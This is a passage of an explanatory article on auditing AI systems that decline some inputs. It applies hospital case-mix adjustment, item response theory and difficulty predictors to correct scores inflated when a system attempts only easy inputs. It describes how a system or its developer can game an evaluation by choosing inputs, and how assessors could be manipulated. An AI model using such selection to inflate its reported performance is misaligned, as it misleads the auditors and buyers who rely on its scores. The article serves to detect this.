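# Predicting difficulty from raw inputs to adjust the scores of AI systems that choose what to attempt

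## What is case-mix adjustment, and how does choosing easy inputs get past it?

Case-mix adjustment corrects a provider's results for the difficulty of the cases it handled. Health services use it to compare hospitals, because a hospital that admits sicker patients will record more deaths even if its care is excellent. The same problem arises with AI systems that may decline some inputs. A system that declines the inputs it would have got wrong earns a higher score without being more capable, so anyone checking the score has to work out how hard the remaining inputs were. The usual correction relies on a short list of facts recorded about each case. A newer proposal is to train a large model to estimate difficulty from the complete input.

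### Scores on chosen inputs

Call the AI system under audit the *selecting system*, since it decides which inputs to attempt, and call whoever checks its score from outside the *auditor*. The share of inputs that the system attempts is its *coverage*. Its average score on those inputs is its *selective score*. What the auditor often wants is the *full-workload score*, the average the system would get if it had to attempt everything. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, call this last quantity the counterfactual score, because it describes answers that the system never gave. A simple identity connects them:

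full-workload score = coverage × selective score + (1 − coverage) × average score on declined inputs

The auditor can observe everything on the right-hand side except the final average. If the system declined inputs at random, that average would match the selective score, apart from sampling noise, and the score would need no correction. Choe and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic. Systems are allowed to decline so that they can avoid inputs they are likely to get wrong.

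The effect on published scores can be large. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what language models know about named entities, classifies each response as matching the entity's description, wrong, or declined. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave matching responses for 38.80% of the entities. Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, so Llama declined about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Llama's selective score, the share of its attempted responses that matched, is therefore 56% and Gemma's is 40%, even though both gave the same number of matching responses. These figures don't show whether Llama would have done better or worse than Gemma on the entities it declined.

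Counting every declined input as a failure doesn't help either. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions it attempted and 55.7% of all questions, having declined 13%. The second figure is the lowest possible score for the full workload, since it assumes that GPT-5 would have failed every question it declined. If it would have answered all of them correctly, its full-workload score would have been nearly 69%.

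Declining a question is sometimes the correct response. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, some questions have no right option, and a system should decline them. ChatGPT Astra was right on 54.0% of the questions it answered, against 29.1% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. But Astra declined 68.6% of all questions and Sol only 1.1%, and Astra also declined 63.0% of the questions that did have a right option. Some of Astra's lead may well come from knowledge, and some may come from which questions it chose to answer. The two accuracy scores count only answered questions, so they can't be used to separate these effects.

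The division doesn't matter for some purposes. A clinic that passes every declined scan to a radiologist may need only the selective score and the coverage. In an example from Choe and colleagues where it does matter, a firm offers a free image classifier that may decline and a paid version that always answers, and a customer wants to use the free one to judge how good the paid one would be. The declined inputs also matter when a system's withheld answers serve as a backup in an emergency, and when a buyer has to compare two systems with different coverage. One common way to compare them is to apply a fixed penalty for each declined input, but somebody then has to decide how many refusals are as bad as one error, and there is often no principled way to do that.

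### How statisticians compare hospitals

Hospital statisticians usually ask whether more patients died than one would expect, given the patients the hospital treated. They don't generally try to estimate what would have happened to patients it never admitted.

The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) publishes a ratio of this kind, and CIHI's *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (2022) sets out the whole calculation. It covers 74 diagnosis groups, which together account for about 80% of deaths in hospital. For each group CIHI fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to records from all the acute hospitals in Canada. The model uses these facts about each patient:

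- age
- sex
- length of stay, in six bands
- whether the admission was elective or urgent
- a comorbidity group, based on a weighted count of the other illnesses the patient arrived with
- whether the patient came by transfer from another acute hospital
- whether the patient had COVID-19

Each fact has a weight that CIHI has estimated from the national data. To get one patient's risk, CIHI adds up the weights that apply and a constant for the diagnosis group, then converts the total, S, into a probability of death with the formula p = e^S ÷ (1 + e^S). The sum of these probabilities over all the hospital's patients is the expected number of deaths, E. CIHI divides the observed number of deaths, O, by E and multiplies the result by 100. If a hospital's patients have risks that add up to 200 and 240 of them die, O/E is 1.2, so the hospital's mortality is a fifth higher than expected from the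 national data for patients with the same recorded characteristics.

An AI audit counts successes, so an O/E above 1 is good, whereas for a hospital it is bad. The adjustment otherwise has the same components. The facts on CIHI's list are *hand-coded covariates*, meaning features that people chose in advance and recorded for each case. For AI requests, they might be topic, length, language or a severity grade. The *expected score* is the average predicted success on the attempted inputs, and the auditor compares the observed score with it. Length of stay, one of the items on CIHI's list, would be a poor example to follow because it is known only after treatment and depends partly on the treatment. A measure of an input's difficulty should come from the input alone.

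England has a similar ratio, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, which compares the deaths at each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) with a national baseline. In the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), 11 of 118 trusts had more deaths than expected, 8 had fewer, and 99 fell within the expected range. NHS England describes a high value as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation and says the indicator does not measure quality of care.

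One reason for the caution is that hospital records can leave out how severe a patient's condition is. NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated* (2019) states that the English models don't adjust for severity because the hospital dataset doesn't capture it. If a trust treats an unusually high or low proportion of seriously ill patients with some condition, its expected deaths will not reflect that. CIHI has the same problem. Its *Accessing HSMR results*, a page of answers to hospitals' questions, lists severity of illness among the factors that may matter and acknowledges that "we were not able to control for everything."

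More detailed records improve case-mix adjustment up to a point. The US government's risk model for deaths after stroke is moving from grouped conditions to individual diagnosis codes, according to a summary by the Quality Reporting Center (2026). But two patients with the same code can still have very different chances of dying, and the model will assign them the same risk unless they differ in some other recorded fact.

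### A thousand requests in one category

An example shows how much a system can gain from this gap by choosing its inputs. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests and labels them all "billing question". Half are easy and half are hard, but nobody has recorded which are which. A system of ordinary ability succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones. If it attempts all 1,000, it succeeds on 700, so the auditor's records show a 70% success rate for billing questions.

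Suppose a second system has the same ability but is allowed to decline requests, and can tell the easy ones from the hard ones. It attempts the 500 easy requests and succeeds on 450, so its coverage is 0.5 and its selective score is 0.9. The auditor applies case-mix adjustment, finds that all 500 attempted requests are billing questions, and expects 0.7 × 500 = 350 successes. O/E is 450 ÷ 350, or 1.29, and the observed score exceeds the expected one by 20 percentage points. All of that excess comes from the choice of requests. An auditor who knew which requests were easy would have expected 450 successes and found an O/E of 1.

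The table adds two more systems. The weaker one succeeds on 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and the stronger one on 98% and 82%.

| System | Attempts | Successes | Expected from category | O/E | Expected from true difficulty | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1.00 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary | 500 easy | 450 | 350 | 1.29 | 450 | 1.00 |
| Weaker | 500 easy | 400 | 350 | 1.14 | 450 | 0.89 |
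| Stronger | all 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 1.29 | 700 | 1.29 |

If the adjustment uses only the category, an ordinary system that attempts the easy half gets the same ratio as a system that is much better. A weaker system, which would have succeeded on 60% of the full workload, scores above average. Adjusting for true difficulty corrects both scores.

A system can gain from this even if it sometimes mistakes hard requests for easy ones. If a share q of its attempted requests are easy, an ordinary system scores 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), which exceeds the category average by 0.4 × (q − 0.5). A system that picks no better than chance has q = 0.5 and gains nothing, while one with q = 0.75 gains 10 points. The advantage left after adjustment is called *residual selection*. Here it depends on how much difficulty varies within the recorded category and how closely the system's choices follow that variation.

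Both problems are likely to be worse for AI systems than for hospitals. Patients reach a hospital through geography, referrals and ambulance routes, so if they are sicker than their records suggest, that is often an accident. A selecting system decides whether to attempt each input after seeing the whole input. Its *selection cue* is whatever it uses to tell easy inputs from hard ones. For a billing question, the cue might be an ambiguous sentence, a missing invoice number, or two complaints tangled together in one message. A record that only labels the request "billing question" captures none of these. A system that is honestly trying to avoid errors would choose the same requests as one trying to inflate its score. If its developer profits from a high adjusted score, the developer has an incentive like that of a health insurer whose payments depend on recorded diagnoses and who gains by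 enrolling people healthier than their records suggest.

Adding more categories by hand narrows the gap, but somebody has to think of each one, and the selecting system may respond to features that nobody has named. The auditor can instead train a model, the *difficulty predictor*, to estimate the chance that a specified system or group succeeds on an input, using the full text or image rather than recorded categories. The average of those estimates over the attempted inputs then replaces the category average as the expected score.

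### Two measures of a predictor

How much of the 20 points such a predictor removes depends partly on how well it separates easy requests from hard ones. Researchers commonly report two measures of this separation.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, by Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), defines *explained variance*, or R squared, as the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. A predictor scores 0 if it predicts the average outcome for every input, and 1 if it predicts every outcome exactly. The *AUC* (area under the curve, or c-statistic) is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the model does no better than random guessing, according to *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide to models that estimate the risks of surgery.

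The billing questions show what values of R squared and AUC to hope for. The category average assigns 0.7 to every request, so its R squared is 0 and its AUC is 0.5. A predictor that knew exactly which requests were easy would remove the whole excess, but its R squared would be only 0.19 and its AUC 0.74. R squared is this low because the outcomes have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the difference between easy and hard requests accounts for only 0.04 of that (each group's success rate is 0.2 away from the average, and 0.2 squared is 0.04). The rest is luck. For example, the system fails on half of the hard requests, and no feature of the request determines which ones. A low R squared can therefore mean either that the predictor has missed something important or that there was little more to find.

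Medical models show a similar pattern. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients whose data had not been used to build it. Its AUC was 0.81, but its R squared was below 0.2 on both of the versions they computed. They also used O/E to check the model instead of a hospital and found 1.01, so the total number of predicted deaths was almost exactly right. An O/E near 1 gives an auditor little reassurance by itself. The category average for billing questions also has an O/E of exactly 1 when an ordinary system attempts all 1,000 requests, but it is wrong by 20 points when the system attempts only the easy half.

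## How does an auditor build a difficulty predictor and use it in the adjustment?

An auditor can build a difficulty predictor and use it in the adjustment in seven steps:

1. Save a large collection of inputs exactly as they stood before the selecting system touched them, including the ones it declined.
2. Have other systems or people attempt all of them. These are the *reference systems*, and their results define what counts as difficult.
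3. Turn the results into a difficulty label for each input.
4. Train a model to predict the label from the raw text or image.
5. Check the model's probabilities on inputs that it never saw in training.
6. Average its predictions over the inputs that the selecting system attempted, which gives the expected score.
7. Subtract the expected score from the observed one.

The auditor needs a model to predict difficulty because new requests keep arriving and reference results cost money. If the reference systems had attempted every input in the audit, the auditor could use their results directly. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one coding agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at $350 to $500.

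The reference systems should not have the option to decline, or their results will contain the same problem the auditor is trying to correct. Exam statisticians know this problem from students who skip questions. In the test data that *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analyses, the chance of answering some questions, mostly in mathematics, depended on ability, and ignoring the skipped answers affected the estimates of question difficulty. Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, handle this by modelling each student's tendency to skip alongside ability. With language models, it is simpler to tell them to answer everything. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with 12 versions of four small open models, which got between 35% and 61% of the questions right.

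### Labels from item response theory

The simplest label is the share of reference systems that succeeded. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) defines difficulty this way for coding agents. Exam boards similarly place new, unscored questions in live exams and record the proportion of students who answer correctly, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes. But a success rate also depends on which systems made the attempts. Suppose only strong systems tried one request, only weak systems tried another, and half succeeded on each. The first request is harder, but both get the same label.

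*Item response theory* (IRT), a family of models from exam statistics, gets around this by giving each system an ability, θ, and each input a difficulty, b. In its simplest version, called the Rasch or one-parameter model, only the gap between the two matters:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A system has a 50% chance of succeeding on an input whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. If the ordinary system in the billing example has an ability of 0, the easy requests have a difficulty of −2.2, because it succeeds on 90% of them, and the hard ones have a difficulty of 0, because it succeeds on 50%. A system with an ability of 1.5 should then succeed on 98% of the easy requests and 82% of the hard ones, which are the stronger system's figures in the earlier table.

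The auditor estimates θ and b from a table with a row for each reference system and a column for each input, choosing the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. The table can have missing entries, because the model accounts for which systems attempted which inputs. Since only the difference θ − b enters the formula, the auditor also has to fix the zero point, for example by setting the average ability to 0.

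If every reference system gets an input right, its difficulty estimate drifts towards minus infinity, because any sufficiently low difficulty would explain the results. Researchers often drop such inputs. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), for example, removed questions with identical responses before fitting the model. An auditor should keep such inputs, because they are the ones a selecting system is most likely to attempt. Adding a prior, a starting assumption about how difficulties are spread, keeps the estimates finite.

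More complex versions of IRT add a second number for how sharply an input separates strong systems from weak ones, and sometimes a third for the chance of a lucky guess. Truong and colleagues tried both on results from 172 language models, and neither did better than the Rasch model.

### From labels to a predictor

IRT alone cannot estimate the difficulty of a new input, because it uses only the table of results, not the content of the inputs. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) proposed a general way to do this. They gathered results on 18 benchmarks, from diabetes diagnosis and handwritten digits to theorem proving and sentiment analysis, with between 10 and 2,310 AI systems for each. They estimated one-parameter difficulties for the inputs in each benchmark, then trained standard regression models to predict those difficulties from the inputs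 themselves.

Rank correlation measured how well the models predicted difficulty. It is 1 if a model puts the inputs in the right order of difficulty and about 0 if its order is no better than random. On the twelve benchmarks that describe each input by a list of features, random forests (models that average many decision trees) worked best, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.90 and an average of 0.79. When the label was the average error rate instead of the IRT difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.65. On three of the four benchmarks that supply raw images, a neural network for image recognition reached 0.83 or more.

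Predictions were poor on the other three benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, no network scored above 0.12. The two text benchmarks reached 0.18 and 0.01, with larger errors than predicting the average difficulty every time would have given. Each text benchmark had fewer than 900 examples, which may explain part of the failure. But CIFAR-10 had 60,000 images and results from 156 systems, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found no easy explanation for the poor predictions there. On a benchmark of printed letters, they also found that the features most useful for predicting difficulty were not the ones most useful for identifying the letter. So a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at predicting which instances are hard.

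Recent difficulty predictors for text start from a pretrained language model. Truong and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and fitted a linear model that predicts difficulty from those numbers. They estimated the systems' abilities and the linear model's weights together. Ge and colleagues fitted the IRT model first, froze its difficulty estimates, and then predicted them with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. This two-stage method gave better predictions in their tests, and it lets an auditor inspect the difficulty estimates before training a predictor on them.

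An auditor can also skip the difficulty label and predict success directly, using a model usually called an *assessor*. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) credits the idea to work by Hernández-Orallo and others in 2022, and describes an assessor as an external system that predicts another system's scores from the input and that system's characteristics, without running it or seeing its output. An assessor can cover one system or many. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares assessors built on ratings of each task's demands, on word embeddings, and on the raw text, using a fine-tuned language model for the last.

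Researchers mostly build assessors to keep a system away from inputs it would fail on, which is the opposite of an audit's purpose. For example, *100 instances is all you need* (2024) recounts how a small external model made it possible to reject almost half of the failures of much larger models before running them. A company could raise its system's selective score by putting such a model in front of it, and an auditor with the same model could work out how much of the score came from that filtering.

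### Excess and reweighting

Before using the predictor, the auditor checks its *calibration*. Among held-out inputs to which the predictor gives a probability of about 0.8, the reference systems should succeed about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A common summary measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. For the billing questions, the category average has a Brier score of 0.21, and a predictor that correctly separated easy requests from hard ones would get 0.17. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell successes from failures, so an auditor should also check calibration separately.

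If the model predicts IRT difficulties, the auditor should compute each reference system's probability of success from its own ability, then average the probabilities to get the pool's expected score. Putting the pool's average ability into the formula gives the wrong expected score. For example, if two reference systems have abilities of −2 and 2, their chances of success on an input of difficulty 1 are about 5% and 73%, which average to 39%. A system with their average ability, 0, would have a 27% chance.

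The comparison itself is simple. If the selecting system attempted n inputs, yᵢ is its result on input i, and p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability for that input, then:

adjusted excess = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)

The sum covers only attempted inputs, so the result is the selective score minus the expected score. In the billing example, with 500 easy requests attempted, the result has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from chance alone. An excess of 20 points is therefore far larger than chance would produce, but an excess of 2 points could be due to chance. This standard error doesn't account for errors in the predictor.

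Those errors can leave most of the excess in place. Suppose the predictor sorts the 1,000 billing requests into an "easy" pile and a "hard" pile of 500 each, and three quarters of each pile belong there. Ordinary systems succeed on 80% of the first pile and 60% of the second, so a well-calibrated predictor gives those two probabilities. The selecting system attempts only the 500 requests that really are easy, of which 375 are in the "easy" pile and 125 in the "hard" pile. Its expected score is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, and its observed score is 0.9. The adjustment removes only 5 of the 20 points of excess, even though the predictor sorted 75% of the requests correctly and passed its calibration check.

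The adjusted excess compares the system with the reference systems on the inputs it attempted. An auditor who wants the full-workload score instead can *reweight* the attempted inputs to resemble the full workload. Suppose an ordinary system attempts 450 of the 500 easy requests and 150 of the 500 hard ones. It succeeds on 405 and 75, so its selective score is 480 ÷ 600, or 80%. The auditor groups requests by predicted difficulty and counts each easy attempt 500 ÷ 450 times and each hard attempt 500 ÷ 150 times. The weighted successes come to 450 + 250 = 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, which is the correct full-workload score. Each hard attempt counts more than three times, so chance results among them have a large effect on the estimate. If the system had attempted no hard requests, the auditor could not use this method to estimate its full-workload score.

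### Whose difficulty to predict

The predictor and the adjustment both depend on the choice of reference systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define difficulty relative to a population, so an input has one difficulty for people and another for AI systems. An auditor can use people, a pool of other AI systems, or the selecting system itself as the reference, and the adjusted score means something different in each case.

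People are a natural reference for a system that will do work people do now. A buyer can then read the excess as how much better or worse the system did than people would have done on the same inputs. Ge and colleagues cite a finding that a task's IRT difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for it, but the match between human and machine difficulty is far from complete. Checking forty invoices against each other is tedious and error-prone for a person and may be trivial for software. If the selecting system picks such requests, labels from people will mark them as hard, and the system will get credit for work that any similar system would have done well. The labels should also come from people's results, not their opinions about what looks hard for a machine. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which people predicted GPT-4's successes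 only slightly better than by guessing.

An auditor can have a pool of other AI systems attempt every input for little money, and these systems probably share many of the selecting system's weaknesses. But the pool's results don't reflect the selecting system's unusual strengths. Suppose half of a workload is in English and half in Portuguese, and the pool succeeds on 90% of the English requests and 50% of the Portuguese ones. The selecting system would succeed on 50% of the English requests and 90% of the Portuguese ones, but it attempts only the Portuguese half. Its adjusted excess is 40 points, which correctly measures how much better it handles those requests than the pool does. Over the full workload, however, it would score 70%, the same as the pool. The 40 points should therefore matter to a buyer who needs only the Portuguese requests handled, but not to one who needs the whole workload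 done.

Language models do differ in this way, though the differences seem fairly modest in general benchmarks. Truong and colleagues predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.83 when they gave each model a single ability across 22 datasets, and 0.87 when they gave it a separate ability for each dataset.

The third choice is to train the predictor on the selecting system's own results, which exist only for inputs the system attempted. If the predictor fits those results well, the expected score will be close to the observed one, and the adjusted excess will be near zero whatever the system's quality. Such a predictor could still help estimate how the system would have done on the inputs it declined, but it would fail at that in the billing example. Its training data would cover only easy requests, with a 90% success rate, and would give no evidence that the declined requests are harder.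 Choe and colleagues combine predictions like these with reweighting in a doubly robust estimator, which still needs some attempts on every kind of input.

As a compromise, an auditor can use IRT with difficulties estimated from the pool and only the ability estimated from the selecting system. This works for the billing questions. The system's 90% on requests of difficulty −2.2 implies an ability of 0, and hence 50% on the hard requests and 70% overall, which is correct. The method fails badly for the Portuguese specialist. A success rate of 90% on the half that is hard for the pool implies an ability of 2.2, so the formula predicts 99% on the English half, where the true figure is 50%. The method assumes that the same inputs are hard for the selecting system and the pool. An auditor could test this assumption by having the system attempt a random sample of inputs, if its developer agrees.

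An auditor who has no results from the selecting system can sometimes still estimate its ability. Ge and colleagues split a coding agent's ability into the ability of its language model plus that of its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. If both parts appear in other agents' results, their sum estimates the ability of a combination nobody has run. The auditor could then set an expected score for an agent of that ability, instead of for the pool as a whole.

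### Keeping the system's own work out

The auditor has to decide which inputs the predictor gets, because a high-capacity model will use anything that improves its predictions. If the inputs include the selecting system's answers as well as the requests, a good enough predictor will detect which answers are wrong. Every system's expected score will then match its observed score, and even the stronger system from the earlier table would have an adjusted excess of zero.

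Epidemiologists call this kind of mistake *over-adjustment*, an adjustment that increases bias instead of reducing it. It often happens when a researcher adjusts for a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces its effect. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can move the estimate in any direction, not only towards zero as many researchers expect. In its simulated example, women with more education have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. After adjusting for smoking, the difference is 13 points. Education reduces smoking and smoking raises the risk, so the adjustment removes a real benefit of education and leaves only the paths through which education raises the risk.

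The same could happen in an AI audit. Suppose the reference systems tend to write longer answers to hard requests, and the predictor sees the length of each answer. It will learn to treat long answers as a sign of difficulty. A selecting system that always writes at length will then get a low expected score and a large adjusted excess, even if its requests were easy and its answers no better than average. A user's follow-up complaint would be an even worse input, because it results from the failure the auditor is trying to measure.

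The first step is to save the inputs before the system starts working on them. If the system asks a clarifying question, the user's reply is a result of the system's work, so the predictor shouldn't use it. Similarly, the *eCQM QICore Content Implementation Guide* says that the clinical data for one US hospital mortality measure should reflect patients' condition "when they first present to the hospital."

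The predictor may, however, use information that the selecting system can't access, provided that it doesn't depend on what the system did. Ge and colleagues improved their predictor's output by giving it the correct solution and the tests for each coding task, along with the task description. The solutions and tests contain no information about any agent's performance, because people wrote them in advance.

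Pacchiardi and colleagues don't let assessors in their benchmark use a system's outputs, partly so that the system can't manipulate the assessors. They do let assessors read the system's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input. Using activations would be a mistake for an auditor comparing several systems, because each system has different activations and the expected scores would no longer come from a common standard.

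### The nearest published tests

This procedure takes its comparison of observed with expected results from hospital statistics, its difficulty labels from exam research, and its predictors from AI evaluation. Several published studies have tested parts of it, but none appears to have tested the whole procedure on an AI system that chooses its own inputs.

Truong and colleagues tested whether IRT can correct for an unusually easy or hard selection of questions. From each dataset they drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each, and scored a model whose results hadn't been used to estimate the difficulties. The ability estimates from the subsets were in line with the estimate from the full dataset, while the plain average score was often far off. This is encouraging for the arithmetic of the adjustment, but the researchers selected the subsets using the same difficulties they then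 adjusted for. A system that chooses its own questions might select on something the difficulties don't capture. The difficulties also came from actual results, so the experiment didn't test the effect of errors in predicting them from text.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies models that can decline to answer questions. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by having GPT-4o answer it 20 times, with the answer options shuffled, and taking the share of correct answers. They included this score in their analysis of what drives a model to decline a question, but did not use it to correct any model's accuracy.

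Moon's experiment comes closest to having the right data. It records which questions each of the 12 model versions declined when it had the choice, and what each version answered when it had to attempt every question, so the full-workload scores are known. The study has no difficulty predictor, but a researcher could add one. Because the 12 versions come from four model families, the researcher could train the predictor on three families' forced answers, apply the adjustment to the questions the fourth family chose to answer, and compare the adjusted score with that family's full-workload score.

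## When does seeing the whole input make the adjustment valid?

Adjusting scores with a difficulty predictor trained on the full input is valid only if the auditor has recorded all the information the system had about each input, and the predictor captures whatever the system uses to tell easy inputs from hard ones. To estimate the score on the full workload, the auditor also needs the system to attempt at least some inputs of every kind.

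### Information outside the recorded input

Choe and colleagues treat each declined input as a missing score so they can use statistical methods for incomplete data. Whether those methods work depends on why the values are missing. Suppose people with high incomes tend to leave the income question on a form blank, and nothing else on the form indicates their income. The average of the answers will be too low, and no analysis of the forms can correct it. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), drawing on work by Donald Rubin from 1976, calls such a gap "non-ignorable" because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If the form also asks for people's jobs, and job explains why some people skip the income question, a statistician can estimate the missing incomes from the answers of people with the same job.

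The second situation is called *missing at random*. In an AI audit, it means that among inputs identical in everything the auditor records, whether the system attempts one is unrelated to how well it would do.

Scores can be missing at random even when declined inputs are much harder than attempted ones, as they usually are, provided the recorded input accounts for the difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes language models that learned to decline problems because their training penalised wrong answers. The paper also reports how another model, trained without any penalty, did on the problems each of these models declined. That model was right less often on every set of declined problems than on the full set, though on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, it still solved a third of those that one of the models had declined.

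Choe and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the test data are independent of the training data. After training, the system's answer is a fixed function of the input, so its score depends only on the input and the correct answer. Its decision depends only on the input and perhaps some internal randomness, like a coin flip. For a given input, the score can therefore vary only with the correct answer, and the decision only with the coin flip. The coin flip is unrelated to the correct answer, so the decision and the score are unrelated for that input.

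This is the main theoretical argument for using raw inputs instead of hand-coded covariates. The proof works when "a given input" means the full input that the system read, because the decision and the score are unrelated among requests with exactly the same text. It doesn't apply when the input is described only as "a billing question", or by any list of covariates that leaves out something the system used. Among the 1,000 billing questions, the decision and the score are closely related because the system attempts the easy requests and declines the hard ones.

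The guarantee fails if the system was trained on the test data. If it has memorised some of the test answers, its decision to attempt a question can depend on the answer as well as the question. A predictor might rate a memorised question as hard, and the system would get credit for solving it. Choe and colleagues recommend test data that the developer has never had, such as a hospital's own patient records.

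The guarantee also fails if the auditor saves only part of what the system read. Suppose a customer writes, "My bill is wrong again." The system may also have the earlier complaint, the customer's account history and the time of the message, while the auditor has only those five words. Two requests that look identical to the auditor can then differ in difficulty in a way the system can detect. The auditor can fix this by saving everything the system had when the request arrived.

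Tools are harder to deal with, because a system can use them to get new information after it receives the input. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search the web while answering medical exam questions. The answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one benchmark, MedMCQA, could be found online. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, got 72% of that benchmark right without its search tool and 87% with it. It got 98% on a group of 324 questions for which a search had turned up the answer. If this agent could decline questions and attempted only those 324, a predictor given only the questions could not anticipate its score.

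Controlling what the tools can return is a better solution than giving the search results to the predictor, which can't solve the problem because those results are partly a product of the system's own work. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment where they can't retrieve test material, and recording every search and page visit so that an auditor can check for leaks.

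The proof also assumes that a system always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same request can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a system drafts an answer to each of the 500 hard billing requests, checks the draft, and declines if it finds a mistake. If half its drafts are right and its check is perfect, it will submit 250 answers, all correct. No feature of the requests separates the 250 it attempted from the 250 it declined, so even a perfect difficulty predictor would predict a score of 50%. The remaining 50-point excess measures the system's ability to catch its own mistakes, which many buyers would pay for. But if the system had to submit every draft, its full-workload score on these requests would still be 50%.

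### The part of difficulty that the predictor misses

If the system has no outside information and its answers are only as good as an ordinary system's, a correct adjustment leaves no excess. Any excess that remains is therefore residual selection, which has an exact formula.

Let d be the true probability that an ordinary system succeeds on an input, m the predictor's estimate of that probability, and A the selecting system's decision, which is 1 if it attempts the input and 0 if it declines. The system's average success on the inputs it attempts is the average of d over those inputs, and its expected score is the average of m over the same inputs. So

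excess left = average of (d − m) over attempted inputs = E[(d − m) × A] ÷ coverage

where E stands for an average over the full workload. If the predictor is calibrated, m and d have the same average over the full workload, so d − m averages zero. In that case E[(d − m) × A] is simply the covariance of d − m and A, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

excess left = Cov(d − m, A) ÷ coverage

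The covariance is positive when the system tends to attempt inputs that are easier than the predictor estimates. If the system is better or worse than an ordinary one, its adjusted excess is this quantity plus its true advantage or disadvantage on the inputs it attempted.

The predictor that correctly sorted 75% of the billing requests removed only 5 of the 20 points of excess. Suppose a better predictor also sorts the requests into two piles of 500 but is right 80% of the time. Its calibrated prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for every request in the "easy" pile and 0.58 for every request in the "hard" pile. The table shows the results when three systems of ordinary ability each attempt 500 requests.

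| Requests attempted | Selective score | Expected from category | Expected from predictor | Excess left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the easy ones | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.772 | 12.8 points |
| Exactly the predictor's easy pile | 0.820 | 0.700 | 0.820 | 0 |
| 400 easy and 100 hard, with mistakes unrelated to the predictor's | 0.820 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 7.7 points |

The first system attempts the 500 requests that really are easy, of which 400 are in the easy pile and 100 in the hard pile. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.772. The adjustment removes 7.2 of the 20 points of excess, or 36%. The second system picks the same requests as the predictor, mistakes included, and the adjustment removes its whole excess. The third picks easy requests as accurately as the second but makes different mistakes, and the adjustment leaves nearly two thirds of its 12-point excess.

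All three rows use the same predictor, with the same accuracy, R squared and AUC, and it is perfectly calibrated. Yet it removes all of the excess in one row and about a third in the other two. An auditor should therefore judge a predictor for this purpose by whether its errors are related to the system's choices, not by its overall accuracy.

A predictor can be poor by ordinary standards and still be good enough. If a system chooses requests only by their length, a predictor that has learned how success varies with length will remove the whole excess, even if it misses everything else that makes requests hard. A fairly accurate predictor can also fall short. If a system picks out exactly the easy requests, a predictor that sorts a share r of requests correctly removes only (2r − 1)² of the excess. It removes 64% if it is right 90% of the time, and must be right about 97% of the time to remove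 90%. The factor 2r − 1 is squared because mistakes both leave some attempted requests in the wrong group and force a calibrated predictor to assign less extreme probabilities to both groups.

The same formula can be written with a correlation in place of the covariance:

excess left = ρ × σ × √((1 − coverage) ÷ coverage)

Here ρ is the correlation between d − m and A, and σ is the standard deviation of d − m, the typical size of the predictor's errors. For the first system in the table, ρ is 0.8, σ is 0.16 and the square root is 1, which again gives 12.8 points. For the second system, ρ is 0.

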